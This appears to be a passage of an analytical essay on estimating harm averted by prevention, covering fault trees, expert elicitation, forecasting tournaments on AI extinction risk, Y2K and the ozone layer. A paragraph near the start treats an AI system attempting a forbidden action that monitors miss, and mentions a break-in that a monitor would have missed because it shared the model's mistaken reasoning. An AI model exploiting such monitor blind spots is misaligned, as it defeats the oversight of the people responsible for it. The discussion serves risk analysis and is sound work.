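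Errors in the failure rates distort the absolute difference more than the percentage. If each generator failed 3 times in 100, the simple tree should show about 87 averted meltdowns per million years instead of 9.9, while the proportional reduction would change only from 90% to 96%. Omissions from the model have the opposite effect, distorting the percentage more. An analyst has to worry about both kinds of error when the catastrophe is unprecedented.

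A fault tree's ranking can also fail, because the worst weakness may not be in the tree. The simple tree correctly ranks the loss of power above the broken pipe, but it does not include the best improvement, a flood wall. The formula for flawed arguments leads to a similar conclusion for colliders. A safeguard that halved the calculated one-in-a-billion risk would reduce the total risk of one in a million by only 0.05%, unless it also worked against whatever the argument had missed.

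AI developers could draw a fault tree for one of their own systems, in which a model attempts a forbidden action AND the monitors miss it AND the staff cannot undo the damage. Tests can supply some of the rates, as Anthropic's reruns of its break-ins did for the first input. The tests also revealed a shared cause of failure, because the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in relied on the model's own mistaken reasoning. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's average failure rate would therefore understate the risk that both fail. Developers can measure that dependence by running the model and the monitor together, but they cannot measure how often a company, an army or a government would fail to regain control afterwards. The later steps towards a nuclear war cannot be measured either. For all of these steps, analysts have to ask experts for a probability.

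## Expert forecasts in place of frequencies

Nobody can count how often a government has regained control of a rogue AI system, so analysts who need the probability of success ask people to estimate it. The simplest method is to ask one expert for a guess. Better methods use precisely worded questions and compare the experts' answers with known outcomes, though that comparison is the hardest part to apply to a one-shot catastrophe.

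### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Many fields rely on expert estimates for quantities that nobody can measure in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a procedure called the classical model, which Cooke and others proposed in 1988. It gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty:

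1. Analysts write the target questions, along with calibration questions from the same field. They know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.
2. For every question, each expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The analysts compare the ranges with the true answers to the calibration questions. Each expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone with sound ranges would do at least as badly by chance.
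4. They multiply this by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. They average the experts' answers to the target questions, weighted by the combined scores. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, three or more of ten true answers will still fall outside them about 7% of the time, but five or more will do so only 0.2% of the time.

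Most experts do badly on this test. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy score above 5%, and about a third scored below 0.01%. Experts' opinions of their colleagues can't replace the test, because they reflect experience and publications but not performance. In Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but this comparison used the same calibration questions that had set the weights. Analysts can rarely check the answers to the target questions, so they usually set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test those weights on the rest.

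One application estimated a counterfactual, as an evaluator of averted harm has to. Ships that entered the Great Lakes through the St Lawrence Seaway brought invasive species. Researchers asked nine experts how much fishing and other benefits the lakes would have provided without those species. They also asked thirteen calibration questions about 2006 figures that US agencies had not yet published. Seven experts received no weight, and the other two put the loss at about $138 million a year. Sport fishing accounted for $106 million of this, and they gave a 5% chance that its loss exceeded $800 million. The researchers could use the published figures to test the experts' knowledge of the real lakes, but had no way to test their estimates for lakes without the invasive species.

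Experts can state probabilities for a one-shot catastrophe, and analysts can average them. To score the experts, however, analysts need known outcomes, which they can get only from smaller questions, such as next year's results on an AI benchmark. Colson and Cooke warn that calibration questions must be close to the target question, because success on general-knowledge questions does not predict success on questions in an expert's own field. They also note that there may be no predictive expertise to find when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may have little idea how companies and armies would respond to an AI system that had escaped control.

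### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with a scoring rule. The Brier score of a forecast f is (f − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A person who believes that the probability is p expects a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which is lowest when f = p. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy, and statisticians call a rule with this property proper. But the organisers need to know y. For human extinction by 2100, they will not learn it in time to pay anyone, and if y turns out to be 1 there will be nobody to pay.

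Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. They can score the forecasts within days, even for a question about the next century.

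Whether rewarding forecasters for agreement encourages honesty depends on what they expect of one another. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and any of these would win. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two must do it as well to win. This works only if they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer.

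Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. They rewarded one group for predicting the real outcomes and a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the first group did slightly better than the second.

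The superforecasters in the experiment were competing for a prize for predicting real outcomes, so anyone trying to match them had good reason to look for the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes the design as closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted forecast is used in place of the outcome. The experiment did not test two teams that predict each other. When neither team will ever be scored against a real outcome, each has less reason to expect the other to be right.

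A second study did use two teams, which forecast in August 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year with no change of policy and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. However, agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Their combined median forecast with no change of policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked, though most of the real ones were less strict.

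### The 2022 tournament and its successors

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to see whether specialists and superforecasters could persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts, and used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future.

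Few people changed their minds, and the two groups remained far apart on the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Among the experts, a quarter gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This is a problem for reciprocal scoring, because more and less worried forecasters can all work hard, honestly report what they expect the others to say, and still not converge.

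Some of the short-range questions now have answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, and they were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, but the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

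This record is not enough to tell whose extinction forecast to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of any long-range risk. The olympiad result favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of 3.7, but an extinction forecast also depends on what happens after powerful AI arrives, and none of the 38 answers is direct evidence about that.

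In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave different probabilities depending on how quickly AI progresses before 2030:

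| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures cannot show whether opinion has moved since 2022, because killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction. The survey's respondents also estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster's estimate was 70%, and the median expert's was 62%. A general tendency to play down AI's dangers is therefore unlikely to explain why superforecasters gave extinction such a low probability.

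The panel can also show whether people change their minds as evidence arrives. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first repeated question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The panel also forecasts smaller disasters and government actions, which will provide some feedback if the questions are worded exactly. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.

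### Whether a track record can expose overestimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good results on ordinary questions are no reason to trust a forecast of AI extinction, because a track record cannot show that someone overestimates rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports the true probability of an event, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

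A logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and a higher score is better. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a true probability p below ε, where F's average advantage is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, the advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions. Chance differences between the two sets of questions then obscure this small advantage, and the number of forecasts needed to detect it grows as 1/ε⁴, which gives 100 million. Including the constants they left out would raise this to about 2 billion.

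But tournaments can give everyone the same questions. F and G then have identical scores on 99% of them, so only the variation in the difference between their scores matters. Its variance is also about ε²/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average advantage is 1.645 times its standard error:

ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(ε²/4N), so N = 4 × 1.645²/ε² ≈ 108,000

The bell-curve approximation is rough here because only about five of the improbable events would occur in a sample of this size. A more exact calculation gives about 140,000. For the Brier score, the bell-curve approximation gives about 81,000 instead of a trillion.

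No tournament asks 100,000 questions, but F and G would agree on nearly all of them. A test limited to events with probabilities below 1% would need about 1,400. G's error is also mild, since the average event in that range has a probability of 0.5%, which G only doubles. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. By the rule of three, 300 independent questions of that kind would be enough to expose the error, because almost certainly none of the events would happen.

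Organisers can therefore detect large overestimates of rare events if they ask enough questions about such events and score them separately. In the total score, a small advantage on ordinary questions would outweigh the error and hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that the test questions would not be similar enough to questions about AI risk. The 300 test questions would have to concern things like bank failures and earthquakes, and someone who judges those well might still greatly overestimate the risk from AI.

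They also argue that the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates, because anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The best report is the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one. That average is the forecaster's actual probability for the event and the right number for calculating expected deaths, so reporting it is not an exaggeration. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic rule for extreme risks because it separates small probabilities better than the Brier rule. They oppose penalising underestimates even more heavily, which some people favour because the stakes are so high. They would rather give policymakers unbiased forecasts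 and let them decide how cautious to be.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give probabilities still have beliefs about the risk but express them less clearly. Readers interpret words such as "negligible" very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves object to a US official who called a 15% risk of doom optimistic, saying an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. Stating probabilities as numbers also makes contradictions easier to spot. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, and would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand if that attack happened. The last two numbers imply a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

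The defenders also say that stated probabilities make people accountable, since anyone can see who was repeatedly surprised by AI progress. The 2022 tournament supports this claim for forecasts of AI progress but not for forecasts of extinction. Clear and consistent numbers can still be wrong, so the defenders' reply does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates they cannot justify. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, who could include a foundation choosing which research to fund.

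### The difference between two forecasts

A foundation that wants to know how much harm a research programme averts needs forecasts of the risk with and without the programme. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues call the difference between these forecasts "absolute risk mitigation". They concede that nobody can check this difference against an outcome, because only one of the two worlds will exist.

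Suppose the programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a hundredth of its value. Someone who starts from the AI experts' median would lower their forecast from 3% to 2.97%, and someone who starts from the superforecasters' median would lower it from 0.38% to 0.3762%. With a world population of 8 billion, the programme would avert 2.4 million expected deaths from the first starting point and about 300,000 from the second. The two medians differ by 2.62 percentage points, which is 87 times the larger reduction.

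Disagreement about the level of risk need not hide the effect, because each person can subtract one of their own forecasts from the other. Random error in each forecast is a bigger problem. If a forecaster's answers near 3% vary randomly by about half a percentage point, the difference between two of them varies by about 0.7 points. More than 2,000 independent forecasters would then be needed for an average reduction of 0.03 points to be twice its standard error. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and adding more would not remove any error they all shared.

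The wording of the two questions can also mislead. If governments impose mask mandates when an epidemic is severe, a forecaster may expect more deaths in a year with a mandate than in a year without one, even while believing that masks save lives. Similarly, funders may spend more on AI safety if AI starts to look dangerous, so forecasters could give a higher risk if spending is high than if it is low. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if someone imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. The 2026 panel's questions about slow and rapid progress were not worded this way, so the fivefold difference in risk by 2100 is not an estimate of what a policy to slow AI down would achieve.

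Even a well-worded pair of questions leaves open whether the estimate of deaths prevented is right. Forecasters in the COVID-19 study expected the best combination of policies to prevent about 40,000 deaths in 2020, but their forecast of total deaths was 99,000 too low. The estimate of 40,000 could still be right if their forecasts with and without the policies were too low by the same number. If the policies would instead have prevented the same proportion of a larger total, they would have saved about 54,000 lives. The actual death toll cannot show which figure is correct because the United States never adopted that combination nationwide.

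Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock ran into the same difficulty when they estimated the value of their own research. They assumed a 10% risk of human extinction from biological threats by 2100, which a policy chosen on ordinary expert advice would reduce by two percentage points. They then assumed that four improvements in forecasting would multiply this reduction:

2 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.3 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

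With a billion lives at stake, the extra 2.3 percentage points amount to 23 million expected lives saved. These effect sizes are admittedly guesswork. If the third improvement went wrong and multiplied the reduction by 0.7 instead of 1.1, the gain would fall to about 7 million expected lives.

An evaluator could ask forecasters directly what proportion of the risk the research removes, which avoids subtracting two nearly equal forecasts. Forecasters can estimate a proportion such as one hundredth more reliably than they can distinguish a 3% risk from a 2.97% risk. But to answer well, they would need to know what other researchers, companies and governments would have done without the research.

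## Estimating what would have happened without prevention

Forecasters who estimate how much risk a programme removes have to imagine a world without the programme. Medical researchers can usually observe people who went without the treatment, but no such group exists for a measure that protects the whole world against an event that can happen only once. Evaluators have tried two alternatives. After the year-2000 bug, they compared well-prepared countries and firms with unprepared ones. For the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists used physics and chemistry to calculate what would have happened without prevention.

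### Potential outcomes and comparison groups

Statisticians write averted burden as the difference between two potential outcomes for the same unit, which may be a person, a town or a country. Y(0) is the harm without the measure, and Y(1) is the harm with it:

averted burden = Y(0) − Y(1)

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit. Doctors can see Y(1) for a vaccinated child but never that child's Y(0). Evaluators therefore estimate an average over many units.

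In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the measure. Suppose researchers randomly assign 10,000 volunteers to a vaccine and another 10,000 to a placebo, then record 20 cases of disease in the vaccinated group and 40 in the placebo group. The assignment did not depend on age, health or caution, so without the vaccine the groups should have had about the same number of cases. The placebo group's 40 cases are therefore an estimate of Y(0) for the vaccinated group, and the vaccine averted about 20. Chance typically moves such a difference by about 8, the square root of 20 + 40, so it is unlikely to explain a difference of 20.

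Governments seldom choose at random where to introduce a law or health programme. Evaluators can instead compare the change over time in a treated region with the change in an untreated one, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose yearly deaths fall from 50 to 30 per 100,000 in a region with a programme, and from 60 to 50 in a region without it. A before-and-after comparison would credit the programme with averting 20 deaths per 100,000, but subtracting the untreated region's fall of 10 reduces the estimate to 10.

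The two regions may start from different levels, but the method assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the programme. The evaluator has to decide whether that means the same absolute fall or the same proportional fall. Deaths in the untreated region fell by 10 per 100,000, or one sixth. If deaths in the treated region had also fallen by one sixth without the programme, they would have reached 41.7 per 100,000, so the programme would have averted 11.7 per 100,000.

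Both methods also assume that treating one unit leaves the others unaffected. Vaccines often break this assumption, because vaccinated people are less likely to infect their unvaccinated neighbours. The comparison group also benefits, so the difference between the groups understates what the vaccine achieved. Conversely, if guards at one embassy drive attackers to another, comparing the two embassies overstates the harm averted.

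### One world and one outcome

Evaluators of a worldwide treaty or safeguard see only Y(1), the outcome with the measure in place. Comparing outcomes before and after the measure does not help if the catastrophe is unprecedented, because the count is zero in both periods.

The outcome itself does provide some evidence, but not on the question people most want to answer. Suppose someone considers three explanations before a predicted disaster is due, and then nothing happens:

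| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of a quiet outcome | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger was real and prevention worked | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| There was no serious danger | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| The danger was real and prevention failed | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The absence of a catastrophe rules out failed prevention. It is equally likely whether prevention worked or there was no danger (a likelihood ratio of 1), so these two explanations remain equally probable, but each is more probable than before. Supporters of the programme and sceptics can therefore both truthfully cite the outcome as evidence for their explanation.

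The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation prevents the visible harm that would have shown it was necessary. If a hazard persists for many years, a long period without a disaster can at least count as evidence against high estimates of the risk. If the danger has a fixed date, evaluators can observe only one event, so they need to compare countries or organizations that prepared less with those that prepared more.

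### The year-2000 bug and those who did little about it

Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, which could make a computer read 2000 as 1900. One program with this fault would be a nuisance, but people feared that many programs, along with microchips in machinery, would fail on the same night and disrupt power, banking and telephones.

Y2K repairs were very expensive. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) cites estimates of A$12 billion for Australia and as much as US$500 billion for the world. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell 1999), a report for the US Commerce Department, put American spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas 2017) gives a worldwide range of $300–500 billion, which its author, the software engineer Martyn Thomas, calls "not well evidenced".

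Very little seemed to go wrong. When the new year reached New Zealand and Australia, the worst reported failure was a bus-ticket machine with the wrong date. Nobody could have learned much from this if every country and company had prepared equally well, but preparation varied widely, and Quiggin uses three groups for comparison.

The first is countries that started late, above all Italy. Its official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian organisations repaired only their critical systems, and many experts thought even those repairs were inadequate. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the US and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet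 Italy had no more serious trouble than Australia.

Small businesses also did much less than large ones. The United States had more than 23 million of them, and surveys before the date suggested that many were not ready. Few reported failures when they reopened in January.

Quiggin's third group is organisations whose 2000 financial year began during 1999. Their accounting and payroll systems had to handle the new date months early, and some of these organisations had prepared poorly. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implies slightly less than two failures in 2000 for each one in 1999. Quiggin knew of no reported failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

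Quiggin infers from these comparisons that most of the money was wasted. He accepts that some critical systems, such as those that must run continuously, needed repair in advance. For everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear, as organisations do with most software faults.

This argument is stronger for having been made before anyone knew the outcome. Quiggin published his doubts in 1999, when the prevailing view was that unprepared countries would suffer badly. The two sides had made different predictions about the same countries, and the sceptics' prediction was correct. But those countries did little while others did a great deal, and defenders of the repair programme based their main reply on that fact.

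### Four replies to the charge of waste

One official explanation was that late starters depended less on computers. This is plausible for the poorest countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that the bug should have done most damage in countries that still relied on old mainframes and programs from the 1970s. However, Italy did spend money on prevention. According to figures that Martyn Thomas quotes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, it spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Total American spending comes to about $580 per line, so if Italy spent little before 1999, it spent about a sixth as much per line overall. Italy is therefore a poor example of a country that did nothing, but the gap in spending is wide enough for a comparison to be informative.

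Defenders have a better explanation, which is that early repairs also helped those who did less. In 1996, repairing old business software cost $1–2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to rise above $4. According to Martyn Thomas, early starters instead paid for automatic repair tools that cut the cost to a few cents, so countries that started late could catch up cheaply. Suppliers also corrected their products for all their customers. An article in The Conversation argues that these worldwide corrections protected places such as South Korea and Russia, which had done little themselves.

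With spillovers, a firm's loss depends both on its own repairs and on everyone else's. Take an invented firm with these losses from the bug:

| | Others make repairs | Nobody else makes repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The firm makes repairs | $5 million | not needed here |
| The firm does nothing | $10 million | $100 million |

Comparing prepared and unprepared firms in January 2000 would reveal the two losses in the first column, which differ by $5 million. If the firm's own repairs cost $20 million, it would have done better to wait. Yet the repairs made by the firm and everyone else together averted $95 million. Nobody could observe the $100 million loss, because it would have happened only if nobody had made repairs. If the bug had never been very dangerous and that loss had been $12 million, the first column would have been the same.

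Three weeks before 1 January 2000, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* on a survey of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge University. None of the faults they had found would have been serious if left until January, and Anderson concluded that the university would have been little worse off if it had done nothing. But suppliers had corrected some systems that would otherwise have failed, including all the affected major equipment, such as medical scanners. The survey is therefore good evidence about what the university gained from its own work but poor evidence about what it gained from its suppliers' work.

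Quiggin has two answers to the argument from spillovers. First, if the danger required checking vast numbers of individual devices, as the official account held, a country could not have relied on work done abroad. Second, if countries could rely on work done abroad, Australia could have done so too. The second answer is strong as advice to Australia, whose A$12 billion was only a few per cent of world spending. It does not extend to the United States or the large software suppliers, since someone had to develop the tools and corrections that others used.

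The next reply is that many failures went unreported. The US government's final report noted that over 70% of surveyed companies had experienced year-2000 faults before 1 January 2000, and that the public knew about almost none of them. Martyn Thomas lists dozens of failures after that date, including 15 reactor shutdowns, a halt in oil supplies to Istanbul and the loss of US satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. A botched repair caused the satellite failure, so it should be counted as a harm caused by prevention.

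Unreported failures show that the fault was real, but they also partly support Quiggin, since most went unreported because staff had repaired them quickly. However, fix on failure requires someone to notice the failure, so it is a bad strategy for systems that can go wrong without stopping. From January 2000, a program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

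The last reply is that comparing countries reveals little about what would have happened if nobody had repaired critical systems, such as those in power stations and banks. Even Italy repaired some of these systems, as Quiggin himself reports, and Brown and Campbell found that the best-prepared American industries were energy, finance, telecommunications and transport.

The financial-year argument has a similar gap. By the rule of three, a year without critical failures is compatible with an expected number as high as three, and so with five or six in 2000, which is still far from a collapse. The larger problem is that payroll systems that worked in 1999 were weak evidence about a factory's controls. Brown and Campbell note that errors before the date change mostly affected forecasting and scheduling, while most faulty embedded chips would fail when the date changed.

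### Setting the clock forward

Engineers could find out more directly what an unrepaired system would do by setting its clock to 31 December 1999 and watching it. This produced something close to Y(0) for that system, and they could still repair it before the real date.

In 1997 the car maker Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in Michigan, and the security system locked everyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility did the same in 1998, and its reactor shut down. The food company Kraft examined 832 industrial controllers, of which about 83 used dates, and found faults in about 4% of those, or roughly three. If one of these had failed, Kraft would have had to stop a production line, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked.

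Both sides can use these results. The tests prove that some unrepaired systems would have failed, so the danger was real. They also suggest that faults in machinery were rare and that at least some machines would have failed safely, as the reactor did. A reader of the forum post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* thought these cheap tests must have been the decisive reason the repair effort succeeded, since they showed organisations what would happen if they did nothing.

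The tests covered single systems, though, and people had mainly feared many failures at once. Ten reactors that safely shut themselves down on the same winter night could still black out a region. An analyst could combine the test results in a fault tree, but would need to know which systems shared a fault and which depended on one another. Martyn Thomas concedes that systems turned out to be less tightly connected than experts had feared, and that suppliers, consultants and others had exaggerated the threat.

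The evidence supports Quiggin's criticism of the money that small firms and late-starting countries spent, or would have spent, on checking unimportant equipment. It does not show that most of the world's spending was wasted, because nobody separated spending on critical systems from spending on unimportant ones, or repairs that helped only their owner from repairs that helped everyone.

### Why the dispute was still open 25 years later

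Governments made little attempt to find out what the money had achieved. Australia's report on its programme was 17 pages long, and the United States' report was about 30 pages without appendices. Quiggin found no cost-benefit analysis in the Australian report, and most of the American one summarised what the responsible council had done. Both countries had planned to continue work after the date, but they ended it within months.

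In January 2000, officials could have run a cheap and useful study by drawing a random sample of small businesses, asking what each had repaired and how much it had spent, and comparing their losses over the following months. Within a few years, the people and records needed for it had dispersed. Even if done in time, the survey would have measured only the value of a firm's own repairs.

Few organisations had a reason to commission an estimate of what would have happened without the Y2K programme. Quiggin argues that managers who had done nothing could expect lawsuits if their systems failed, especially in the United States, whereas those who overspent could credit their own efforts when little went wrong. After 1 January 2000, supporters of the programme did not want to put its success at risk, and sceptics had no budget for research. Quiggin thinks the threat of lawsuits also explains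 why the panic was greatest in English-speaking countries, which rely more on private litigation.

In *Y2K*, an essay for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin reports that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there is still almost no peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits. He attributes much of the disagreement to people's different experiences. Programmers in large organisations had found and fixed real faults, while small businesses had heard warnings of ruin and then seen nothing happen.

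The comments below the essay support his argument. One engineer recalled faults in software for laboratories that tested millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin answered that this was how the problem would look from inside an organisation that depended on correct dates. A programmer complained that the press would have called preparation a waste if nothing happened, and a lack of preparation foolish even if nothing happened.

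The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Programmers usually defend the claim that repairs prevented failures, while Quiggin disputes the claim that they were worth their cost. Both could be right, because a programme might prevent thousands of failures and still cost more than repairing them afterwards.

### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

No part of the world could serve as a comparison group for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments signed it in 1987, and later strengthened it, to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as well as similar gases that contain bromine. CFCs, which industry used in refrigerators and spray cans, break down in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. They last for decades and spread through the whole atmosphere wherever people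 release them, so a country that ignored the treaty would still have benefited from everyone else's compliance.

Scientists therefore calculate Y(0) with a model of the atmosphere. They run it once with the gases people actually released and once with the gases people might have released without a treaty. Researchers call the second run the "world avoided". The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the treaty.

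In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated this world to 2065, assuming that production of the harmful gases grew by 3% a year. The simulated Earth lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The model generated its own winds and temperatures, so it could include the effects of ozone loss on the climate. But its weather in any given year did not match the real weather, so researchers could not use it to work out what the treaty had changed in a particular year, such as 2011.

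Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, asked what the treaty had achieved by 2013. Their model calculated the chemistry of the atmosphere in cells 2.8 degrees wide, in 32 layers up to about 60 kilometres. They ran it twice with the same winds and temperatures, reconstructed from observations for 1979–2013. The first run used measured concentrations of ozone-depleting gases, and the second assumed that production of these gases rose by 3% a year from 1987.

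The clearest difference was over the Arctic in the unusually cold winter of 2010–11. The amount of ozone overhead fell to a minimum of about 230 Dobson units, just above the threshold of 220 for an ozone hole. In the simulation without the treaty, the minimum was below 120, and the Arctic hole was about as large as the Antarctic one of the 1990s. By 2013 the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger. Sunburning ultraviolet would have been 8–12% stronger in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and more than 14% stronger in northern Europe.

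Using the same weather in both runs leaves out a feedback. A world with less ozone would have had a colder stratosphere over Antarctica, and the cold would have led to still more ozone loss. Chipperfield and colleagues think they slightly underestimated the Antarctic loss as a result. They preferred this small error to the temperature errors of climate models, because ozone loss near the poles depends heavily on temperature.

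### Why scientists trust the simulations

Nobody can compare the world-avoided run with measurements, so its credibility depends on other tests of the same equations. Laboratory experiments had established how chlorine and bromine destroy ozone. The run with the treaty also matched satellite measurements of ozone to within a few Dobson units at middle latitudes and in the Arctic spring, and to within 10 in the tropics, and it reproduced the low of 2011.

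*Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* describes a comparison of models with ground-level ultraviolet readings from 17 sites between 73° north and the South Pole. From 1996 to 2018 the readings showed small trends or none, as models that included the treaty had predicted. Models without the treaty gave an increase of 10–20% at latitudes below 50°.

By themselves, these matches confirm only the model of the treated world. Someone who believed that CFCs were harmless would also have expected flat ultraviolet readings. The evidence against that belief comes from changes in chlorine and temperature. Chlorine in the lower atmosphere rose until 1993 and then fell slowly, while stratospheric temperatures differed greatly between places and years, and ozone responded to both as the chemistry predicts. Cold Arctic winters destroyed about a third of the ozone overhead and warm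 ones almost none. In the Antarctic lower stratosphere, chlorine already removes nearly all the ozone each spring. The simulated Arctic hole of 2011 therefore relied on chemistry that had already been observed, with Antarctic conditions occurring in the Arctic.

Recovery is a further test: if chlorine causes the damage, the damage should shrink as chlorine falls. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. This fits the prediction, although one mild season proves little because weather also changes the hole from year to year.

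Early ozone models show how badly such a calculation can fail. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) recall in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that scientists forecast a threat to the ozone layer in the 1970s, but that the loss over Antarctica in the mid-1980s was far worse than they had expected. The early models lacked the reactions that take place on cloud particles in the polar stratosphere, and scientists discovered this only after observing the loss. A world-avoided simulation run in 1980 would therefore have greatly underestimated the harm averted, even if it followed the best science of its time.

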